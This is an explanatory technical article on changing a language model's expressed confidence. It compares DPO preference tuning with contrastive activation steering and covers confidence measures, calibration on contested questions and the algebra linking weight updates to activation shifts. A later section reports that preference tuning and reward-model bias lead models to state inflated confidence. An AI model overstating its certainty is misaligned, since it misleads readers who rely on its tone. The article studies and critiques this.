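# Changing how confidently a language model answers: preference fine-tuning compared with activation steering

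## What expressed confidence is and how it is measured on contested questions

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers and researchers often want to change how sure its answers sound, because readers who cannot check an answer tend to rely on its tone. There are two main ways to do this. Preference tuning changes the weights by training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the numbers the model computes while producing each token. Comparing the two methods requires a measure of how sure an answer sounds, but the usual measures depend on knowing the right answer, and informed people disagree about the right answer to a contested question.

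Historians still argue over the primary cause of the Bronze Age collapse, the breakdown of several eastern Mediterranean states around 1200 BC. A model might answer "Drought caused it," "Drought was probably the main cause, though some historians put more weight on invasion," or "Drought was the main cause, and I would put that at 60%." All three answers take the same side, or stance, but they differ in expressed confidence, the degree of certainty that the text conveys. "Invaders caused it" takes a different stance but expresses the same confidence as the first answer.

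Internal confidence is separate from expressed confidence, and researchers compute it from the model's output probabilities or from agreement among repeated answers. Suppose the model answers the question twenty times, with some randomness in token choice, and names drought nineteen times. Its internal confidence in drought is high, even if all nineteen answers are full of "probably" and "perhaps".

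### Measures of expressed confidence

The most direct measure of expressed confidence is a number that the model writes on request, usually between 0 and 100. Models use this scale poorly. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) collected such scores from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions with known answers. Each model's three most common scores made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 to 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those answers were right. In every model, a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than the 0 to 100 scale, though the gain was small for GPT-5.2. A method that lowers the average score from 95 to 90 may therefore have done little more than replace one common score with another.

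The wording of the request also affects the ratings, though usually not by much. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked for confidence in seven ways, using three numerical scales, synonyms for "probability" and lists of phrases running from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain". Their robustness score is one minus the average standard deviation of the ratings given to the same answer. It was 0.986 when they reworded the instruction to answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. The second score means an average standard deviation of about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Some ratings varied far more, and a large Mistral model rated one answer at 0 under five phrasings of the instruction to answer and at 1 under the other five. *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between two wordings in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, on 100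 queries. A correlation stays the same if one wording raises every rating by the same amount, so this result is better evidence that the ranking of answers is stable than that the ratings themselves are.

Xia and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence barely depends on the content of its answer. When a model gave answers with different meanings to the same question, its stated confidence differed between them by at most 0.06 more, on average, than it differed between paraphrases of one answer. They tested only factual questions. If the pattern holds on contested ones, stated confidence reflects the topic more than the side the answer takes. Confidence in an answer can also depend on who gave it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares ratings of the same answer in the model's own turn and in the user's turn, and chat models rate it higher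 when it is in their own turn.

Most users never ask for a number, and the wording is all they get. A lexicon, here a list of hedges such as "may" and "I believe", lets a program count them. The count is cheap and repeatable, and where hedges appear they carry information. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model was right in 79.9% of the answers that it worded as confident, 41.7% of those with "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% of those with "not sure" or "possibly". But 67% of its answers had no hedge word at all. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge, and that hedging separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.56. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.)

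Readers also disagree about what a hedge means. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong et al., 2026) therefore represents each hedging phrase as a distribution over the probabilities that readers might take from it. The mean gives the typical reading, and the concentration measures how closely readers agree. Language models supplied the ratings for the paper's lexicon, so it is unclear how well the distributions fit human readers.

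A judge model, which is a second language model that grades answers against a rubric, can detect caveats that no word list contains, but what it counts as hedging depends on the rubric. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for no hedging, to 5, where a clear position is hard to find, and it counts opposing arguments as hedging alongside statements of uncertainty. On contested questions, this confuses reporting a disagreement with being uncertain, because "historians disagree, and the other camp blames invasion" can be a firm statement about a disagreement. Coarse scales can also miss changes in wording. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested sceptical prompts on settled science, and a judge's grades from 0 to 3 hardly changed, while a continuous measure of consensus-asserting language in a Llama model rose from 0.066 to 0.185. In a Qwen model, the same experiments found that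 tone changed more than stance, so one can change without a matching change in the other.

Abstention, or declining to answer, is the crudest signal of confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between showing the answer to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". Abstention rates ranged from 6% to 83% across four models and two question sets, so comparing one model before and after a change is safer than comparing different models. On political questions, a model may also decline because its training discourages opinions, whatever its internal confidence. Earlier evaluations generally looked at hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, according to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), so a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

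### Measures of internal confidence

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter measures internal confidence. For longer answers, researchers combine the probabilities of all the tokens, and the result depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated.

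Open answers bring a second difficulty, because the same stance can be worded in many ways, which splits its probability among them. Sampling several answers and counting how often the same meaning recurs avoids this problem. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) found that token likelihood became a less reliable measure of confidence on questions with more than one reading, while repetition across samples improved calibration. Ambiguous questions are only partly like contested ones, though, because clarifying what the person asking meant resolves the ambiguity but wouldn't settle the argument over the Bronze Age.

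A model's stated and internal confidence agree only loosely. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models from three families on ten tasks. In the eight tasks with fixed options, they compared the confidence the model stated, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave its chosen option. The question-level correlation averaged 0.135. Putting criticism, approval or even irrelevant remarks before the question raised the stated score and weakened its link to the internal measure. Instructing the models to report their own final-layer probabilities did not significantly improve the agreement.

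In most of Kumaran's tests, stated confidence predicted the later choice to keep or withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for scores on a scale of verbal labels and about 0.02 for token probabilities. He concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to the answer. This interpretation has some appeal for contested questions, since one can observe commitment to a stance without an answer key, but his questions, like those of Zhang and colleagues, all had answer keys.

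### Calibration and its need for an answer key

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}$ their average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 settled questions. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%). It states 60% confidence for the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues found an average ECE of 0.287 in instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow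 requests, and 0.191 in their base versions.

Even on settled questions, a low ECE doesn't mean that a model's stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong.

On a contested question, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ has no agreed value. Sometimes there is a fact of the matter that nobody has established, as with the Bronze Age, and the model could in principle be scored later. For many moral questions, it is unclear whether that will ever be possible. Treating the majority view as correct doesn't solve the problem, because ECE can then penalize a model for matching the spread of human opinion. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows this with pairs of sentences for which 100 people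 each judged how the second relates to the first. Suppose that for each pair, 60 of the 100 choose the same label. A classifier that gives this label a probability of 60% matches the share of people who chose it. Its top label is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, its confidence is 60%, and ECE records an error of 40 points. On the real data, a classifier that reproduced the human votes exactly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained language model. Rescaling RoBERTa's probabilities cut its ECE to 0.03 but hardly brought it closer to the human votes.

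### What can stand in for the answer key

On a contested question, a model's probabilities can be compared with the spread of opinion instead of with a correct answer. Baan and colleagues measure the gap between the two as total variation distance, which for two options is the difference in the probability given to either one. If experts split 60 to 40 and the model's probabilities split 90 to 10, the distance is 0.3. The result can depend on whose opinions are counted, because the public can be divided on a matter that specialists regard as settled.

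The spread also doesn't show whether people disagree with one another or are each undecided. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares two imagined populations viewing Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. In the first, half the viewers see a peaceful night and feel content, while the other half think of a distant home and feel sad. In the second, every viewer is torn between the two feelings. A 50/50 prediction is calibrated for both. The populations differ in the mutual information between a person's belief and their choice, which measures how much knowing the belief helps to predict the choice. It is one bit in the first population and zero in the second.

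This affects what a good hedge on a contested question should include. If historians are confident but split, a fair answer describes both camps and their reasons. If they share the same doubt, it explains that the evidence is thin. "I am 50% sure" conveys neither. Li and colleagues trained models to list the beliefs in a population, how common each is and how people who hold it would choose. On OpinionQA's survey questions, this predicted the real answers more closely than any other method they tried. However, these predictions are about what people choose and don't measure the model's own confidence in a stance.

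A second replacement is a norm for how often a model should hedge. In an audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), for instance, a well-calibrated model should hedge on at least 67% of contested topics. That figure is a convention, and a model could meet it with empty qualifiers.

Consistency across framings can be measured without a survey or a convention. A model's confidence should stay the same when only the wording of a question changes, and Xia and colleagues point out that their robustness measure requires no correctness labels. Rewording alone is too easy a test, since a model that states 90% confidence in every answer passes it. Reversing the claim is a harder test, because giving 90% to both "drought was the main cause" and "drought was not the main cause" is contradictory. Consistency is still only a minimum requirement, because a model can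 be consistent and still far too confident.

### Selectivity

Selectivity compares how much a method changes a model's answers to the intended questions with how much it changes its answers to all others. Suppose a method raises the share of hedged answers on contested questions from 40% to 80% (40 percentage points). If hedging on settled questions, those with an agreed answer, rises from 5% to 10% (5 points), the method has mostly changed what it was meant to change. If it rises from 5% to 60% (55 points), the model has become vaguer about everything, including facts such as the boiling point of water.

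The raw rates should be reported alongside the difference, because they determine how reliably a hedge indicates that a question is contested. With equal numbers of contested and settled questions, 40 of every 45 hedged answers (89%) concern a contested question before the change. The share is still 89% (80 of 90) in the first case, but it falls to 57% (80 of 140) in the second, where a hedge is little better than chance as a sign of real dispute.

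### Where the two methods act

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands long) called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, combines it with information from earlier positions, and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

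Preference tuning changes the model's weights, so it affects how the model processes every later prompt. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a scaled vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The original behaviour returns when the vector is no longer added. Either method can change the confidence a model states as a number without changing how firmly its prose is worded. Training on short numerical answers may not carry over to essays, and a vector added at a middle layer affects the text only to the extent that later layers turn it into different token probabilities.

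## What preference tuning and steering each change inside the model

### The DPO loss

To make a model hedge more with DPO, a developer needs pairs of answers in which the preferred one hedges and the rejected one doesn't. For the question about the Bronze Age collapse, the preferred answer might begin "Arguably, drought was the main cause" and the rejected one "Clearly, drought was the main cause". Both should take the same stance, because training favours whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If the hedged answers blamed drought and the firm ones blamed invaders, the model would also learn to blame drought.

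Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define a loss that is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)\bigr],\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before training. $\Delta$ is how much training has changed the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it starts at zero. The logistic function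 $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy. It comes from an earlier objective, which was to maximize a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's.

Training adjusts the weights against the gradient of the loss. For one pair, the gradient is

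$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Each step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ scales the size of this push for each pair. It starts at 0.5, approaches 0 as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises far above its value in the frozen copy, and approaches 1 as the ratio falls far below that value. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, training without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

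The loss depends only on how probable the two answers are relative to each other. If the probabilities of "Clearly" and "Arguably" both fall by half, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability can go to a third opening that no annotator compared. The loss also has no term for confidence, so it does not separate hedges that fit the evidence from hedges that annotators happen to like.

### Contrastive activation addition

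Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a form of activation steering, also starts from pairs. In the usual form, described in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025), both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. In a pair for steering towards hedging, option A might be "Drought clearly caused it" and option B "Drought was arguably the main cause", with one text ending in A and the other in B. Unless the designer varies which letter marks the hedged option, the steering vector will partly encode the difference between the letters.

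The next step is to run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the token for the answer letter. This gives $h_i^{+}$ for the text with the wanted answer and $h_i^{-}$ for the other. Averaging the differences over $N$ pairs gives the steering vector:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\bigr)$$

While the model writes a new answer, steering replaces the residual stream $h$ at that layer with $h'=h+\alpha v$, often at every generated token. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Later layers compute from $h'$ as usual.

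Im and Li prove that adding the mean difference to each $h_i^{-}$ gives a smaller average squared distance to $h_i^{+}$ than adding any other constant vector. The theorem concerns activations, so it doesn't guarantee the best change in the text. The mean difference can also work poorly on individual questions. If hedging moved the activations one way on half of the questions and equally far the opposite way on the rest, the mean would be zero.

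In a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, the mean difference outperformed three other ways of finding a vector on all seven behaviours tested, with every vector added at layer 13. For refusal, the model gave the target answer an average probability of 87.5% with the mean difference, 79.2% with a vector from a trained classifier and 64.5% with the main direction of variation among the differences. These tests used questions with two options and covered behaviours such as refusal and acceptance of human correction, but not confidence.

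### One example through both methods

Suppose the model opens its answer with "Clearly" with probability 0.8 and "Arguably" with probability 0.2, and we want to swap these probabilities. The log-odds of "Arguably", which are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "Clearly", must rise from $\ln(0.2/0.8)=-1.39$ to $+1.39$, a change of 2.77.

If each unit of steering moves the log-odds by 0.5, then moving them by 2.77 requires an $\alpha$ of $2.77/0.5$, or about 5.5. The effect is exactly proportional to $\alpha$ only if the developer adds the vector just before the output matrix, which converts the final state into token scores. At a middle layer, the effect is only approximately proportional, and the approximation usually gets worse as $\alpha$ grows, so the developer tries several values.

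Increasing the log-odds of "Arguably" over "Clearly" by 2.77 multiplies the odds by 16. If the model opens its answer to a settled question with "Clearly" 99% of the time and "Arguably" 1% of the time, this change raises "Arguably" to 14%. The steering vector doesn't encode which questions are contested, so any difference in its effect on contested and settled questions must come from differences already in the model.

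Under DPO, suppose that the answers differ only in their opening word and that the rest of the text is equally likely after either word. The loss then depends only on how far the log-odds have moved. With $\beta=0.1$, it develops as follows:

| Probability of "Arguably" | Change in log-odds | DPO loss | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% (target) | 2.77 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
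| 99.9% | 8.29 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| above 99.9999999% | 22.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At the target, the weight on the pair is still 86% of what it was at the start, so training keeps moving the model past the target. The KL penalty in the original objective doesn't prevent this. It gives a finite optimum when the reward is finite, but a pair that always has the same winner implies an infinite difference in reward.

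In practice, training stops after a fixed number of steps, and the developer can choose the saved version whose hedging rate on held-out questions is closest to the target. A larger $\beta$ also helps, because the loss and the gradient weight are then already small at the target (both about 0.06 for $\beta=1$). If annotators disagree, the loss has a finite optimum. When 80% of them prefer "Arguably", the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=0.8$, with $\Delta$ as the change in log-odds. That gives $\Delta=13.9$ for $\beta=0.1$, far beyond the target, and the target value of 2.77 for $\beta=0.5$. Pairs from settled questions that prefer "Clearly" also limit the change, because all pairs update the same model weights.

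The two methods control the strength of their effect differently. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, used both to make Llama 3.1 8B express emotions. They set a vector's strength by its multiplier and DPO's by the number of training steps. A user can change the multiplier for each answer, whereas each strength of DPO needs its own set of weights. Multipliers from different papers aren't directly comparable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues first scaled every vector to a length of one, while Im and Li multiplied the raw mean difference by values between 0.5 and 3.

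### What is mathematically the same

Some forms of steering are exactly equivalent to a change in the weights. Suppose a layer ends by adding $Wm$ to the residual stream $h$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $m$ is the output of the units before it. Steering after this layer produces $h+Wm+\alpha v$. Giving the layer a constant bias term $\alpha v$ produces the same result, so a developer can store the vector in the model file and run the model without separate steering code. This works only if steering adds the vector at every token, including those of the prompt, because a fixed bias cannot apply only to generated tokens.

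Removing a direction from the activations can also be done by editing the weights. If $u$ is a unit vector, subtracting its component from an activation $h$ gives $h'=(I-uu^{\top})h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $(I-uu^{\top})W$ has the same effect as removing the direction after each of these writes, as long as the edit also covers the token embeddings and any bias terms. If a behaviour disappears after either edit, it depended on that direction.

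Ordinary weight updates fit this picture less neatly. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analysed the feed-forward part of a layer, which in most current models computes

$$\text{GLU}(h)=W_d\bigl(\phi(W_g h)\odot W_u h\bigr)$$

In the feed-forward part, the matrices $W_g$ and $W_u$ each multiply the state $h$. The nonlinear function $\phi$ is applied to one of the results, $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry, and $W_d$ maps the product back to the state space. A small fine-tuning update to $W_g$ changes $W_g h$ by $\Delta W_g h$, while a small steering shift in the state changes it by $W_g\Delta h$. Fine-tuning and steering have effects of the same form, except that an update to $W_d$ adds a term that steering can produce only after the feed-forward part, not before it.

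The shift $\Delta h$ that matches a weight update generally depends on the activation $h$, so fine-tuning is equivalent to a shift that varies with the input. This equivalence holds only for small changes, and even then it is incomplete. A layer adds a computed part $WF(x)$ to its input $x$. Updating $W$ changes only the computed part, while a linear shift applied to the sum treats both parts alike.

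Adila and colleagues also measured how much one trained constant vector per layer can achieve. Averaged across six tasks, the four models they tested scored between 1.7 and 4.7 points lower with these vectors than with full fine-tuning. The gap was much wider for Qwen 3 4B on ListOps, which requires working through long nested lists of operations. The model scored 65.3% with constant vectors and 77.1% with full fine-tuning. An input-dependent shift along one direction per layer reached 63.6%, and one with eight directions reached 74.0%, so on this task the number of directions mattered more than input dependence alone. All six tasks have right answers, and the training imitated correct solutions instead of using preferences. The results are therefore evidence of what constant vectors can express, but not of how well they would control hedging.

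### What differs

Developers often carry out DPO through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which learns a small addition to each of several frozen weight matrices. The smallest version, of rank one, adds $\Delta W=ba^{\top}$, where $a$ and $b$ are learned vectors. For an input $z$, this shifts the matrix's output by $b\,(a^{\top}z)$. The direction $b$ is fixed, but its strength $a^{\top}z$ depends on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes this as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight, and the same algebra applies to language models.

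Because the adapter's effect depends on the input, it can make the model hedge selectively. If $a^{\top}z$ is large when the model processes a contested question and close to zero when it processes a settled one, the adapter changes the answer to the contested question and barely affects the other. DPO can learn such an $a$ if the training data contain both kinds of question. A constant vector would need a separate rule to turn it on and off.

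LoRA usually acts on many matrices in many layers, so it can also alter which earlier tokens the model takes information from. This depends on attention scores, which compare each token with those before it. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) shows that applying LoRA to the matrices behind these scores adds a term $z_i M z_j^{\top}$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the states of the two tokens, as row vectors, and $M$ is a fixed matrix. The adapter can thus raise the score for a particular pair of tokens, such as the verdict in an answer and the word "historians" in the question. Steering with a constant vector also affects attention in later layers, but it adds the same vector at every token.

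The two methods also learn from different amounts of text. The DPO loss covers every token of both answers, so it can teach the model to state a view in the first sentence and describe the opposing view in the third. A CAA vector taken from answer letters captures the difference in activations at one token position, and steering adds that same difference throughout the model's answer. This may be enough to change the tone but not to organize an argument.

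Jafari and colleagues found some support for this distinction. They used DPO to train one set of adapters on many concepts, with the desired concept included in the input. They then compared the average shift for each of 150 concepts with its CAA vector. Across six models, the two pointed in more similar directions for broad changes, such as the language or format of an answer, than for argument framing or discourse development. Putting "arguably" before every claim resembles a change of style, while a fair account of a dispute among historians is closer to argument framing. However, a constant vector other than CAA's might fit these concepts better, and the comparison didn't include confidence.

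### Why a vector can have no effect

Just before the output, the model's score for a token $y$ is the inner product of the final state with that token's row $e_y$ in the output matrix. A vector added at this point changes the log-odds of "Arguably" against "Clearly" by

$$\alpha\,\langle v,\;e_{\text{Arguably}}-e_{\text{Clearly}}\rangle$$

If $v$ is orthogonal to the difference between the two rows, the log-odds stay the same for any $\alpha$. A vector that raises every token's score by the same amount doesn't change the token probabilities, because they depend only on differences between scores.

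At an earlier layer, the vector can also act through the layers that follow. It has little effect if it is nearly orthogonal to every direction that those layers' matrices are sensitive to. This can be true even of a vector that perfectly separates hedged from firm texts in a dataset, since the model may encode information that it never uses when generating text. A poor method of finding the vector causes a related problem. In Im and Li's corrigibility examples, the main direction of variation was nearly orthogonal to the difference between the two kinds of answer, because the examples varied more in other ways.

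Where the vector is added also matters, because information moves from one token to later ones only through attention. A vector added to a prompt token has no effect on later positions if none of them attend to that token. There is no attention after the last layer, so a vector added there affects only the model's next-token prediction at that position.

Later layers can also offset the change. They may write a component in the opposite direction, or the residual stream's norm may grow so much that a vector of fixed length becomes a small part of it. It is hard to tell from the vector's direction whether this has happened. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors for mathematical reasoning at different layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most layers gave similar results, but a vector's effect at a later layer was almost orthogonal to the vector trained for that layer. The intermediate layers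 had changed the effect's direction, and it still worked. Looking only for the original direction could therefore lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the vector had stopped acting. Direction did matter at the layer where the vector was added, since vectors forced to be orthogonal to the original one performed worse.

Finally, a vector can change the probabilities without changing the words. With $\alpha=2$ in the example above, the probability of "Arguably" rises from 20% to 40%, but a program that always picks the most likely token will still write "Clearly". The format of the question can also hide a vector's effect. With one vector from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, the model expressed the intended emotion in 72.7% of free-text answers but chose it from a list in only 1.7% of cases.

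### The claim that DPO is itself steering

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO in effect adds a vector to the model's hidden state, changing it for a prompt $x$ from $h_0(x)$ to approximately $h_0(x)+\alpha v$. The direction $v$ is nearly the same for every prompt. If this is right in general, a steering vector should be able to reproduce any effect DPO has on a model's confidence, and selective hedging would be difficult for both methods.

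Part of the argument is a derivation. Because token scores are inner products with the final state $h(x)$, the log-odds of two candidate next tokens are

$$\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)=\langle h(x),\;e_{y^{+}}-e_{y^{-}}\rangle$$

The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to $h(x)$ is therefore parallel to $e_{y^{+}}-e_{y^{-}}$. Both results are correct for a single choice between two tokens, but the identity holds for any model with this kind of output layer, whether or not it was trained with DPO.

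The algebra doesn't imply a single shared direction. As Jafari and colleagues point out, different pairs of tokens give different directions. The direction for "Arguably" against "Clearly" differs from the one for "may" against "did". For longer answers, the identity is exact only at the first token where they differ, because after that the model is continuing two different texts. Training can also shift hidden states in directions other than the gradient's. DPO changes weights, and a weight change made for one prompt affects the hidden states of other prompts through many layers, which can change the direction of its effect.

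Raina and colleagues found that training LLaMA-2-7B with DPO shifted its final-layer states in nearly the same direction across prompts. They trained the model on two collections of general assistant conversations, recorded the final-layer state for each held-out prompt before and after training, and averaged the shifts into a vector $v^{\star}$. The cosine similarity between the individual shifts and $v^{\star}$ was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 would mean identical directions. When they decomposed the shifts into orthogonal directions, the second was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first.

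This is good evidence for a dominant direction in that model, but a cosine of 0.94 leaves a perpendicular component about a third as long as the whole shift. If the shifts have similar lengths, the two findings together imply that the rest is spread over roughly ten or more weaker directions. It is unclear whether these weaker directions affect wording.

Two further experiments changed the states directly. The first added the difference between two rows of the output matrix, $e_{y^{+}}-e_{y^{-}}$, to the original model's states. This improved the model's alignment scores up to a point, after which the answers drifted from what the prompt had asked for. The second subtracted $v^{\star}$ from the trained model's states, which almost restored the original behaviour. Some restoration is expected, because $v^{\star}$ is defined as the average difference between the two models' states, but the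 result does show that the remaining differences had little influence on the scores used. The paper's conclusion also uses the name $v^{\star}$ for the vector added in the first experiment, although the two are separate quantities, and the paper doesn't report how closely they agree.

The experiments used $\beta=1$, which also favours a simple result. At this value, the worked example loses most of its training pressure once the odds have reversed. The weights may then change only a little, and a constant shift approximates small changes best. A harder test would repeat the measurements at $\beta=0.1$, on the answer tokens as well as the prompt. Cosines well below 0.9 or a strong second direction would count against the claim.

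The paper doesn't compare DPO with other kinds of fine-tuning. If training on the preferred answers alone produced the same cosines, the single direction would be a result of fine-tuning on such data, not of DPO specifically. The broader conclusion that DPO changes how a model behaves but not what it believes also doesn't follow from the geometry, because the number of directions in a shift doesn't measure belief.

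The adapters of Jafari and colleagues are a partial counterexample to the single-direction claim, since DPO training produced shifts that varied with the concept in the input. The number of directions DPO uses probably depends on its training data. One may be enough if the preferred answers are just more helpful in general, or if they hedge on every question. A proper test of the claim would use data in which the preferred answers hedge on contested questions and are plain on settled ones, because the shift would have to shrink or reverse between the two. A single direction could still be enough, since Raina and colleagues allow the strength $\alpha$ to vary with the prompt, but a constant vector could not reproduce such a shift.

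## Training experiments that raise or lower stated confidence

Most preference tuning doesn't target confidence. Annotators pick the answer they prefer, and training makes such answers more likely. Yet models tend to state higher confidence afterwards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions about common sense, before and after preference tuning, and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. Before preference tuning, both models had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and their ratings covered much of the scale. Afterwards, most ratings were near the top. One model was tuned with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the model writes answers, a separate reward model scores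 them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Why preference tuning raises stated confidence

A reward model learns from human comparisons to score answers. To test how much stated confidence alone affects the scores, Leng and colleagues took about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. They made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence rating to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward model ArmoRM gave the confident copy the higher score for 97% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones. When the worse answer in each pair had the high rating and the better answer had the low one, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% when neither answer had a rating.

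The confidence ratings were random, so a high rating was no evidence that an answer was good. PPO with this reward model pushes a model towards giving every answer a rating of 10. DPO has no separate reward model, but researchers can compute the implicit reward $\hat r$ from the trained model's probabilities. In Tulu 2 7B, a model trained with DPO, the confident copy had the higher implicit reward for only 60% of the better answers and 59% of the worse ones.

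The bias depends on the prompt. All 15 reward models in the study favoured high confidence ratings when the prompt asked for a rating. Without that request, the preference was usually weaker. ArmoRM's preference for high ratings fell to 61% for better answers and 53% for worse ones, and StableLM 2 12B favoured low ratings. The worse answers weren't necessarily false, since annotators may reject an answer for its tone or length. The experiment therefore shows that a high rating can raise the reward of a poor answer, but not that reward models favour confident falsehoods.

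Leng and colleagues' results are mixed on whether PPO makes calibration worse than SFT had left it, although they write that it does. They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six sets of questions with answer keys, once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 13 of these 24 comparisons. PPO also raised accuracy in most of them, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that gives nearly every answer a confidence rating of 10.

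A second version of PPO gives clearer evidence that the biased reward can damage stated confidence, though the damage varies between models. In this version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence rating, so the biased reward model scored the ratings directly. ECE was higher than with ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons for Llama, but in only 6 of 12 for Mistral. When Llama answered directly, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six question sets, which is close to chance.

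### Changing what the reward favours

The first remedy, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before PPO begins. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_w,H)-R(y_w,L)\bigr)+\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_l,L)-R(y_l,H)\bigr)\bigr]$$

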